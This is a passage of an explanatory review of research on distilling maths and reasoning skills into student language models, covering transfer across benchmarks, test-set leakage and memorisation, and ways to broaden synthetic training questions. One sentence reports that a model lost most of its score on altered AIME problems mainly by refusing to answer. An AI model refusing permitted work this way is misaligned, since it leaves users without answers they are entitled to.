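| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
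| HeadQA | healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

With reinforcement learning, the student improved on all 12 benchmarks. With either kind of supervised fine-tuning, it got worse on seven, including LiveCodeBench and IFEval. The questions were the same each time, so training on a narrow set of maths problems does not by itself make a student worse at other tasks.

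As in OpenThoughts, supervised fine-tuning on maths data with long reasoning raised scores on difficult science questions and lowered them on programming. Scores on HeadQA, which depends more on remembered medical facts, fell slightly, as ARC scores did in Yue and colleagues' experiment with maths data. Maths training seems to help with science mainly when the problem requires reasoning and the student model already has the facts.

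Some of the losses seem to come from answering in the wrong format rather than from lost ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but the fine-tuned students scored 2.3% and 3.3%. They must often have written something that the grading script could not count as an answer. The drop on OlympiadBench may also be a formatting problem, because the same student had gained 39 points on AIME 2024. The lower scores still matter to a user who needs a usable answer, though a little more training might restore the earlier scores.

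Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. They average the relative gains within a group of benchmarks and divide by the average relative gain in maths, so a value above zero means that training on maths helped elsewhere. Relative gains give too much weight to benchmarks with a low starting score. In the group that covers science, programming and planning, the ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 68.6, a relative gain of more than 500%. On the other three benchmarks in the group, the average relative change was about −1% for the student with long reasoning and +26% for the one with reinforcement learning. Because the gain in maths is the divisor, learning little maths can also raise the index. The student without long reasoning gained least in maths and had by far the highest index for this group, at 741.5%.

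They also applied the index to 15 other models, 14 of them released by other groups. For tasks that need little reasoning, such as CoQA and IFEval, the index was negative for all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8%. This comparison is less convincing than the controlled one because seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that had already learned to follow instructions, and so had more of that ability to lose, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models.

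A wider range of subjects did not prevent the damage. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 232,000 examples that also covered subjects such as chemistry and business. Its index for tasks that need little reasoning was −56.6%, lower than the −41.2% of the student trained only on maths with long reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the wider dataset gave +38.9%. Adding science questions to a set built from MATH may therefore not be enough to preserve a student's ability to follow instructions. The mixture of public datasets that improved Mistral-7B on every benchmark also contained ordinary chat.

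### Why imitation changes more

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the student towards the teacher's wording at every token, including words that have nothing to do with the solution. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own answers, which are already fairly probable, so it can leave most of the wording unchanged. Huan and colleagues checked this by having each trained student write answers, then looking at how the original base model ranked the same tokens.

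One of their prompts asks for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. The answer from the student trained by reinforcement learning had 14 tokens that changed rank, including the brackets and "formally". The fine-tuned student's answer had 158, including many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which belong in a long maths solution, not a resignation email. Part of the difference arises because the fine-tuned student's answer was longer. The average change in rank, which does not depend on length in the same way, was 0.98 places with reinforcement learning and 10.6 for the student fine-tuned without long reasoning.

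Huan and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal activations had moved, after reducing them to two dimensions. The explanation fits these measurements less well. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the activations moved almost as far with reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as with long-reasoning fine-tuning (38.2), but the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The student without long reasoning moved three times as far and scored 29.0%. Movement in the activations may accompany the loss of skills, but it doesn't measure how large the loss is.

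Besides the source of the text, the two methods differed in learning rate and in the number of answers used. Huan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. A gap this large is common, but a lower rate for fine-tuning might have preserved more of the student's other skills while leaving it somewhat weaker at mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the student generated roughly 1.1 million answers during training, while the fine-tuned students were trained on about 70,000 from the teacher.

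Raoof and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on narrow questions can produce broad gains. They started from an 8B agent that had already learned from a teacher model's work on SWE-Smith tasks, and trained copies of it on eight sources. The best source was a set of competition problems that each ask for a single Python function. These problems involve no shell commands or multi-file projects, yet the agent's score rose from 23.7% to 35.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 6.7% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The other seven sources raised scores much less. SWE-Smith, which had ranked first of 95 sources for supervised fine-tuning, brought almost no further gain, possibly because the agent had already learned most of what it could from those tasks.

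## Do scores on GSM8K and MATH overstate what the student learned?

Developers trained most of the maths student models described so far on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, or on imitations of them, and then tested the models on the same benchmarks' test questions. Each benchmark's training and test questions come from the same sources, so they match in topic, style and difficulty, and a good score does not show how well the student would do on other mathematics.

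Scores on GSM8K and MATH could mislead for three reasons. The student may have memorised test questions that ended up in its training data. It may be able to solve only questions written in the style of these benchmarks. Or it may have learned the mathematics properly, but only up to the difficulty of the seed questions. In that last case the score is accurate, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of general mathematical ability.

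### Test questions that leak into the training set

OpenMathInstruct-1 contains only new answers to existing training questions, so generating it could not add any test questions. A teacher model that writes new questions can reproduce a test question, either by chance or because the test set was in its pre-training data. The usual safeguard is to search for sequences of words (n-grams) that a training question shares with a test question.

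Toshniwal and colleagues give an example from OpenMathInstruct-2 that such a search would miss. A MATH test question asks how many ways six people can sit at a round table if Fred and Gwen insist on facing each other. In the teacher's version, the pair are Alice and Bob, and the table has six identical chairs. Both answers are 24, but the longest run of words the questions share is "if one is a rotation of the other". Those eight words could appear in any question about round tables, so a filter strict enough to flag them would also delete many harmless questions.

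The filter compared questions by meaning. An embedding model converted each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar lists. A script used these lists to find the five test questions in GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 that were closest to each synthetic question. Llama-3.1-405B then judged whether the synthetic question and each of the five were paraphrases. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, because a model's answer can depend on which text comes first. A single yes among the ten answers was enough to delete the synthetic question. This cut 569,000 new questions, apparently the ones modelled on MATH, to 519,000.

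Not all of the 50,000 deleted questions were real leaks, but deleting too many is safer here than deleting too few. One deleted question asks how many triplets of real numbers a, b and c are the roots of x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0, while the test question asks the same about rational numbers. There are four real triplets but only three rational ones, so a student that had memorised the synthetic answer would get the test question wrong.

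The check also left in many training questions that closely resemble test questions. For example, the test set includes finding the remainder when 5³⁰ is divided by 7, and the training set includes the same problem with 5²⁰⁰⁵ and 27. Such a question gives the student practice in exactly the method the test requires, though it isn't leakage. No filter could remove all such questions without removing most of the dataset.

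Omni-MATH, a set of about 4,400 contest problems, came out after Toshniwal and colleagues had trained their models. They later found about 1.4% of its questions in their training data, which could have raised a score by at most 1.4 points. A bigger limitation is that they checked only the fine-tuning data, so the student's base model could still have been pre-trained on the test questions.

### New questions in the same style

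The most direct test for memorisation is to write new questions that match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write problems without help from language models, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed the checks and became GSM1k. Other annotators correctly picked out the one GSM1k problem among five 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems.

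Some of the models they tested were student models trained for maths. The table lists these alongside the models they were probably fine-tuned from, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.1 | 11.6 | −2.5 |
| Xwin-Math-7B | 55.2 | 49.2 | −6.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 23.6 | 24.6 | +1.1 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | −6.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | −0.8 |
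| Xwin-Math-70B | 80.6 | 77.2 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | −2.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |

All four maths students scored lower on the new questions in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and their scores fell by more than their base models' did. But they kept between 83% and 91% of their improvement from fine-tuning. Xwin-Math-7B, for example, is 41.1 points ahead of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K and 37.6 points ahead on GSM1k. These Xwin-Math models are version 1.0 and score well below the ones in Li and colleagues' paper, so they are probably an earlier release.

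Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test set, since a model tends to give a high probability to text it was trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop on GSM1k was 0.36. Leakage therefore seems to explain part of the drop, but Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it gave the test set a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also overfit indirectly, by collecting data that resembles the benchmark or by keeping the checkpoint that scores best on it. Question augmentation deliberately produces data that resembles the benchmark.

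People could barely tell GSM1k from GSM8K, so differences in style or difficulty are unlikely to explain a lower score on GSM1k. Because the two tests are so similar, a student that does equally well on both may still fail on other kinds of questions.

### Test questions with the details changed

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on the altered ones. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that test questions had leaked into the training data. They also argued that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

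That conclusion now looks too strong. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. With only 100 original questions, a small drop is hard to detect, so the other 12 models may still have had one. For two models, including the maths model Mathstral-7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues found was patterns learned from training data.

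Mirzadeh and colleagues saw much larger drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant remark to the problems. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the irrelevant remark is that five of them were smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

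Those results are for models from 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters the same 100 questions in seven ways, at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the questions contained distracting context, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters the text of AIME problems, which are harder, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost far more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer.

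Small fine-tuned students can still do worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B from 52.9% to 70.7% on GSM-Symbolic, which was still below its GSM8K score. Training that focused on how the quantities in a problem relate to each other raised the GSM-Symbolic score to 79.6%. This 8.9-point difference suggests that the weakness comes partly from how the student is trained, not only from its size.

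### Larger numbers and other writers

Toshniwal and colleagues tested their OpenMath models, which were trained on Mixtral's solutions, on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. OpenMath-CodeLlama-70B scored 84.6% on GSM8K but 66.6% on GSM-Hard, which they took as a sign that their models may not be robust to altered questions. But GPT-4 with a code interpreter dropped slightly more, from 97.0% to 77.6%, so narrow training data is probably not the main cause. Arithmetic can't be the main cause either, since both models can use Python for it. Some of the drop may come from the questions themselves, because a huge number can make an everyday story absurd.

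They also tested the model on problems by other writers, which better tests whether it can handle more than one style. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS contain short elementary word problems, and TabMWP contains questions about tables.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with code interpreter | 97.0 | 94.8 | 92.6 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| OpenMath-CodeLlama-70B | 84.6 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 95.7 | 74.2 |

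GPT-4's lead over the student shrinks from 12.4 points on GSM8K to between 2.0 and 7.9 on the three other sets of word problems, though MAWPS leaves little room for a gap. The lead should have grown on these sets if the student could handle only GSM8K's style. It does grow on TabMWP, to 21.7 points. The student seems to handle other writers' word problems well enough, but not a layout absent from its seed questions.

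### Memorised problems and memorised methods

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for MATH, using 279 of its hardest problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two edited versions of each problem. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while the hard edit, though also small, makes the original method fail. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set, so the results can show which set a model has memorised.

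| Model | Training half, original | Training half, simple edit | Test half, original | Test half, simple edit | All, hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 10.0 |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 27.2 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 78.5 |

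MetaMath-13B, trained on GPT-3.5's rewordings of the seed questions, solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 after a simple edit, so it had clearly memorised many of them. On the test half, it solved six problems before the edit and nine after, which suggests that memorising the seeds did not raise its benchmark score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and NuminaMath-7B-CoT show a milder form of this pattern. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did worse on the test half after the edit, by five problems out of 115, which could be chance. Toshniwal and colleagues had separately doubted whether its developers' n-gram check could catch paraphrases.

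Every model did much worse after the hard edits, partly because the edited problems are designed to need more advanced methods. But in some errors, the model applied the old method where it no longer works. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to this kind of memorisation. Simple edits would not reveal it, because the memorised method still works on them.

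### Harder contests

OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, the 8B student trained on OpenMathInstruct-2, scored 67.8% on MATH but solved only 3 of 30 problems on AIME 2024. The table compares it with Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model and also shows some larger models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.2 | 51.8 | 9/40 | 2/30 | 12.7 |
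| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 16/40 | 3/30 | 22.0 |
| The same, majority of 256 answers | 94.1 | 76.1 | 23/40 | 3/30 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 95.8 | 67.9 | 19/40 | 6/30 | 19.0 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-70B | 94.9 | 71.9 | 20/40 | 4/30 | 23.1 |
| NuminaMath-72B-CoT | 91.4 | 68.0 | 21/40 | 1/30 | 28.4 |

The low scores on AIME and Omni-MATH are consistent with a real gain on MATH. A fair way to compare gains on easy and hard tests is to use the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. On MATH, the odds rose from 1.1 with Meta's tuning to 2.1 with OpenMathInstruct-2. On Omni-MATH, they rose from 0.15 to 0.28. They also roughly doubled on GSM8K and slightly more than doubled on AMC. If the student had learned only patterns specific to MATH's questions, its advantage should have been smaller on Omni-MATH. The AIME difference, three problems against two, is too small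 to count as evidence either way.

Omni-MATH differs from MATH in both style and difficulty, so its scores alone can't show which difference holds the student back. MATH's own difficulty levels help separate the two, because the style stays much the same from level 1 to level 5. A Mistral-7B student trained on half a million examples from OpenMathInstruct-1 solved 72.4% of level 1 problems and 16.3% of level 5 problems, so difficulty alone can bring accuracy as low as it is on Omni-MATH. OpenMathInstruct-2 also helped on hard problems. Its 8B student led Meta's version by 17.1 points at level 5 and by 6.2 points at level 1, where there was little room to improve.

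A wider range of seed questions may raise the limit. NuminaMath-72B-CoT, whose training data includes many competition problems, scored 3.9 points below OpenMath2-Llama3.1-70B on MATH but 5.3 points above it on Omni-MATH. The two have different base models, though, so the training data may not explain these differences.

A student's score also depends on the form of the answers it learns from. Huan and colleagues' student did far better on AIME 2024 when trained on a teacher's long reasoning than when trained on the same teacher's answers without it. OpenMathInstruct-2's solutions are short, and that may explain the 8B student's three correct answers out of 30 as much as the difficulty of the seed questions does.

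## How can training questions be made to cover more subjects?

To cover more than school and competition maths, developers can extract questions from web pages, or have a model write them from documents, lists of concepts or descriptions of people. They can also have a chat model generate requests without a prompt. Each method replaces the seed questions with other starting material, which largely determines the subjects the student model is trained on.

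### Extracting questions from web pages

The web already contains millions of exam questions with answers, scattered among billions of other pages. To build WebInstruct, Yue and colleagues first copied 100,000 problems in various subjects from several quiz and education sites. They trained fastText, a small, fast text classifier, on these problems and 100,000 random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The classifier picked out pages that resembled the quiz problems, about 100 billion tokens from some 600,000 websites. They then used GPT-3.5 to select about 50,000 of these sites that seemed likely to contain questions with answers.

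Yue and colleagues then discarded the pages and kept only the list of sites. They trained a second classifier, using pages from the chosen sites as positive examples and other pages as negative ones. This classifier found 40 billion tokens of text, and after GPT-4 checked the sites again, 18 million pages remained.

Training on these raw pages brought little improvement. A script therefore removed most of the adverts and menus, and Qwen-72B extracted question-and-answer pairs from the text. About 30% of the pages contained them, giving roughly 5 million pairs. Many of the answers included no working. For example, the answer to a question about the distance from the point (3/2, 3/2) to a given line was just 61√(2/905). Two open models, Qwen-72B and Mixtral 8x22B, rewrote the pairs and added the missing steps, which brought the total to 10 million. The rewritten answer to the line question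 gives the distance formula, substitutes the numbers and then goes straight to the known result.

WebInstruct's text comes from web pages and two open models, so the paper's claim that the dataset involves no distillation from GPT-4 is true of the text. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the websites, so closed models influenced which questions the dataset contains.

WebInstruct is also more synthetic than its name suggests. One web page answers a question about how to classify minerals with the list "luster, streak, breakage, and hardness". The rewritten answer adds density, crystal form and chemical composition, which the refining model must have supplied. People compared 50 rewritten question-answer pairs with the originals, judging 78% to be improved and finding new errors in 10%. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

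The choice of refining model affected the student. Yue and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for the same number of steps on each model's version and on the two versions merged:

| Refining model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM | TheoremQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 62.9 | 29.1 | 56.5 | 26.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-72B | 65.4 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 23.5 | 80.8 |
| Both, merged | 65.6 | 31.0 | 60.5 | 24.8 | 81.8 |

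The paper says the merged data consistently did better, but the merged data came first on only three of the five benchmarks. Its average was 0.9 points above Qwen-72B's, a small gain that could come from the greater variety of answers or from chance.

### What WebInstruct added

The full dataset improved all four base models on all seven benchmarks. The table shows the gains in points, calculated from the individual scores.

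| Base model | GSM8K | MATH | TheoremQA | MMLU-STEM | GPQA | ARC | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Yi-34B | 7.7 | 19.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 |

More than half of Mistral-7B's total gain came from GSM8K and MATH. On the other five benchmarks, it gained an average of 8.0 points while Yi-34B gained 2.7, probably because the larger model had already learned more science. Yue and colleagues removed pages that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark question or answer, but a filter like this can miss paraphrases.

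WebInstruct worked best when combined with data from narrower seeds. Mistral-7B averaged 52.8% after training on WebInstruct, 53.4% after training on the mixture of public datasets, and 58.0% after training on WebInstruct and then the mixture. The combination gave the highest score on every benchmark for both Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

The quiz sites serve as WebInstruct's seed dataset, because the first classifier selected pages like theirs. Exam-style questions make up 87% of the pairs, and well over half of the pairs are about mathematics. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the humanities and everyday conversation may be underrepresented. Even so, training on WebInstruct's science questions helped more with other subjects than training on its maths questions did.

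### Writing questions from documents

WebInstruct can only contain questions that someone has already posted. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 2.8 million new questions that a model wrote from existing pages, so a page needed to contain some reasoning but not a question. The pages came from two public collections of pre-training text, one general and one mathematical. A language model scored each page on properties such as technical depth and the amount of reasoning. For pages with top scores, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote a difficult question that made sense without the page, and a short reference answer if the page supported one. The same model then wrote the full answer for the student to learn from.

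About 82% of the questions have a reference answer. In half of the dataset, the reference answer is ten words or longer, which is too long for a simple script to check. The questions also seem fairly hard, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers to them had a median length of 434 words, compared with 354 for its answers to OpenMathInstruct-2's questions. The same model rated 98% of the questions as high quality, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the model had written them.

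Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Base on different amounts of data from several datasets. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with questions from 14 subject groups, including law, history and health.

| Training data | Examples | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | 500,000 | 9.6 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| WebInstruct | 2.8 million | 14.5 | 26.1 | 37.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 500,000 | 50.8 | 25.6 | 32.2 |
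| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 2.8 million | 59.3 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 43.5 |
| NaturalReasoning | 2.8 million | 55.6 | 30.1 | 46.7 |

The student trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 kept improving on MATH with more data, but not on MMLU-Pro. The student trained on NaturalReasoning finished 14.7 points ahead of it on MMLU-Pro. One would expect this if narrow questions limited what a student could learn. No dataset helped much on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%.

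But each dataset's answers come from different models, with WebInstruct's coming from the oldest and weakest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions. The test format also seems to have lowered WebInstruct's score. Yuan and colleagues gave no worked examples in the prompt, whereas Yue and colleagues gave four, and their WebInstruct student, which started from the similar Llama-3-8B, scored 35.8% on MATH. The larger OpenMathInstruct-2 samples also could not have added many new questions, because Yuan and colleagues count only 607,000 distinct ones in that dataset.

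A large, varied collection can also supply questions on a chosen subject. Yuan and colleagues used 250 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond test set to find about 15,000 similar science questions in NaturalReasoning. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 70B model's answers to these questions left its GPQA Diamond score at 31.8%. Fine-tuning it instead on its own answers, filtered by its own judgements of their validity, raised the score to 35.0%. The difference is only about six of the 198 questions, but it fits the earlier evidence that the right questions are not enough if the answers do not suit the student model.

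The seed material here is the pre-training text and the model's criteria for good reasoning. A page of facts about a treaty or a medicine would probably score poorly, however useful it was.

### Checking answers outside mathematics

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to extend automatic answer-checking to other subjects. They returned to the original pages behind WebInstruct and kept questions for which a person had posted an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about a million questions with short, verifiable answers. To reduce the share of maths, they dropped maths questions below university level. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each remaining question eight times. They removed questions it always got right because they were considered too easy, and questions it always got wrong because they were probably faulty. This left about 230,000 questions.

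Even short answers are hard to check outside maths. If a student writes "4.9 N·m" for the work done in pushing a box and the reference answer is "4.9 J", the two are equal, but a script that compares text or formulas marks the answer wrong. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, such a script accepted only 22.2%. Ma and colleagues instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge answers, and it accepted 78.7%.

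They used these questions for reinforcement learning, and compared training on the full set with training on its maths questions alone. SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge in 285 disciplines, and the last column is an average over seven maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Training questions | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 47.7 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths only | 56.9 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
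| Qwen2.5-7B | all subjects | 58.9 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 53.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths only | 64.8 | 35.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | all subjects | 66.6 | 39.5 | 53.9 |

Training on maths questions alone produced more than four fifths of the improvement on MMLU-Pro, but on SuperGPQA it produced only about two fifths for the smaller model and just over half for the larger one. Wider coverage seems to matter most on tests of specialised knowledge, and it barely lowered the smaller model's maths performance. The paper also reports a 1.5-point advantage from training on all subjects for the 7B model on GPQA, but its two tables give that model's score as 34.3% and 38.8%, so the difference is hard to trust. All these results come from reinforcement learning, and training a model to imitate a teacher's text may not give the same pattern.

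### Lists of concepts

A model can write new questions by combining the ideas behind existing ones instead of imitating whole questions. *MathScale* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to identify one or two topics and up to five "knowledge points" for each of about 20,900 seed questions. A topic might be "Money and finance", and a knowledge point might be how to convert fractions to whole numbers. This produced 2,018 topics and 8,892 knowledge points.

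Tang and colleagues connected two concepts if they had appeared in the same seed question. A program then picks a topic and moves at random to related topics and knowledge points. If w_uv is the number of seed questions that share concepts u and v, the chance of moving from u to v is almost exactly

$$p(v\mid u)=\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_{v'}w_{uv'}}$$

The paper's formula takes the logarithm of each count and then its exponential, which cancel out apart from a tiny constant, so the chance of moving to a topic is almost proportional to its count. If "Money and finance" appears 30 times with "Arithmetic operations", 8 times with "Ratio and proportion" and twice with "Exponential growth", the program moves from it to these topics 75%, 20% and 5% of the time. A walk of several steps can bring together concepts that no seed question combined, such as exponential growth and wages. GPT-3.5 then wrote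 a question and answer for each of 2 million combinations.

The seed questions still strongly influence the new ones. Pairs of concepts that are common in the seeds remain common in the new data, and the prompt for each new question includes similar seed questions as examples. GSM8K and MATH supplied 14,971 of the seeds, or 72%. University maths supplied only 1,281, nearly all of them algebra. Of these, 30 were calculus, and none covered linear algebra or differential equations.

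The student still did better on a range of tests than one trained on MetaMath's reworded questions. Both students started from LLaMA-2-7B and had GPT-3.5 as their teacher.

| Test | Questions from this source among the seeds | MetaMath | MathScale | GPT-3.5 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 74.1 |
| MATH | 7,498 | 20.6 | 31.1 | 37.8 |
| University textbooks | 1,281 | 9.4 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
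| Chinese university entrance exams | 0 | 5.9 | 19.6 | 23.2 |
| SAT (102 questions) | 0 | 36.2 | 57.8 | 55.8 |

MathScale's advantage is largest on tests other than GSM8K. It also had about five times as many examples, but when Tang and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, it still led on every test except GSM8K. A student model that nearly matches its teacher on university questions has probably learned about as much as it can from that teacher.

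Tang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the seeds, using 25,000 examples each time. The average score over ten tests was 14.5% with all the seeds and 13.9% with only those from GSM8K and MATH. Removing half the seeds at random gave 14.0%, so limiting the seeds to those two sources did little more harm than random removal. Removing half the knowledge points lowered the average further, to 13.2%. These are small differences between low scores, and a wider list may matter more when the dataset is large enough to use all of it.

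### Personas

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, varied the imagined author of each question instead of its concepts. They used web data to produce a billion short descriptions of people and added one to each prompt. For example, a model might write a maths problem about the rate of an IV drip when given a description of a nurse, or about the angle of a roof when given one of a carpenter.

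According to *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation*, the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper, a 7B student trained on 1.07 million maths problems generated with personas scored 64.9% on MATH, about the same as a version of GPT-4 Turbo. That is a high score for a 2024 model of this size, but a maths test cannot show whether personas widened the range of subjects. If the prompt always asks for a maths problem, personas mainly change the setting. To get questions on law or biology, the developer has to ask for them, or leave the type of question open and rely on the model's stereotypes about what a lawyer or a biologist would want to know.

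Other developers may not be able to repeat the Persona Hub work at full scale. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists the released Persona Hub file at 200,000 personas and two newer public collections at about a million each.

The more recent *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) combines personas with documents. A model reads a rewritten public document, draws one of nine persona types and one of seven question types, such as a calculation or a search for a fact, and writes a question to match. It also writes at least seven criteria for judging the answer, most of which must cite specific values from the document. The document supplies the subject, so the persona and question type only need to vary how the question is put.

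### Requests that a chat model makes up

The group that compared 20 teachers found a way to generate training questions without seed questions. Markers in a chat model's input show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continued the text by writing a request that a user might make. They then gave it that request in the usual format and saved its answer. The method requires control over the markers, so it usually needs an open model.

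The method is also cheap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 3 million examples in 206 GPU-hours, at about $0.12 per thousand, and the 70B version produced 1 million in 614 GPU-hours, at about $1.10 per thousand. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Base on 300,000 examples from each model and on several other datasets. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are corrected for length.

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
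|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations with GPT models | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, a mixture of public datasets | 1 million | 12.9 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| Magpie, 8B model, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 52.2 |
| Magpie, 70B model, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own training (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

The datasets differ in who wrote the answers as well as in their questions. Another comparison by Xu and colleagues tests the effect of the seeds more closely, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated both datasets. One was made with Magpie and the other with Self-Instruct, an older method in which a model imitates a small set of human-written requests. The student trained on the Self-Instruct data scored 7.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.0% for the student trained on the unfiltered Magpie data. The Self-Instruct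 student had 100,000 training examples instead of 300,000, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

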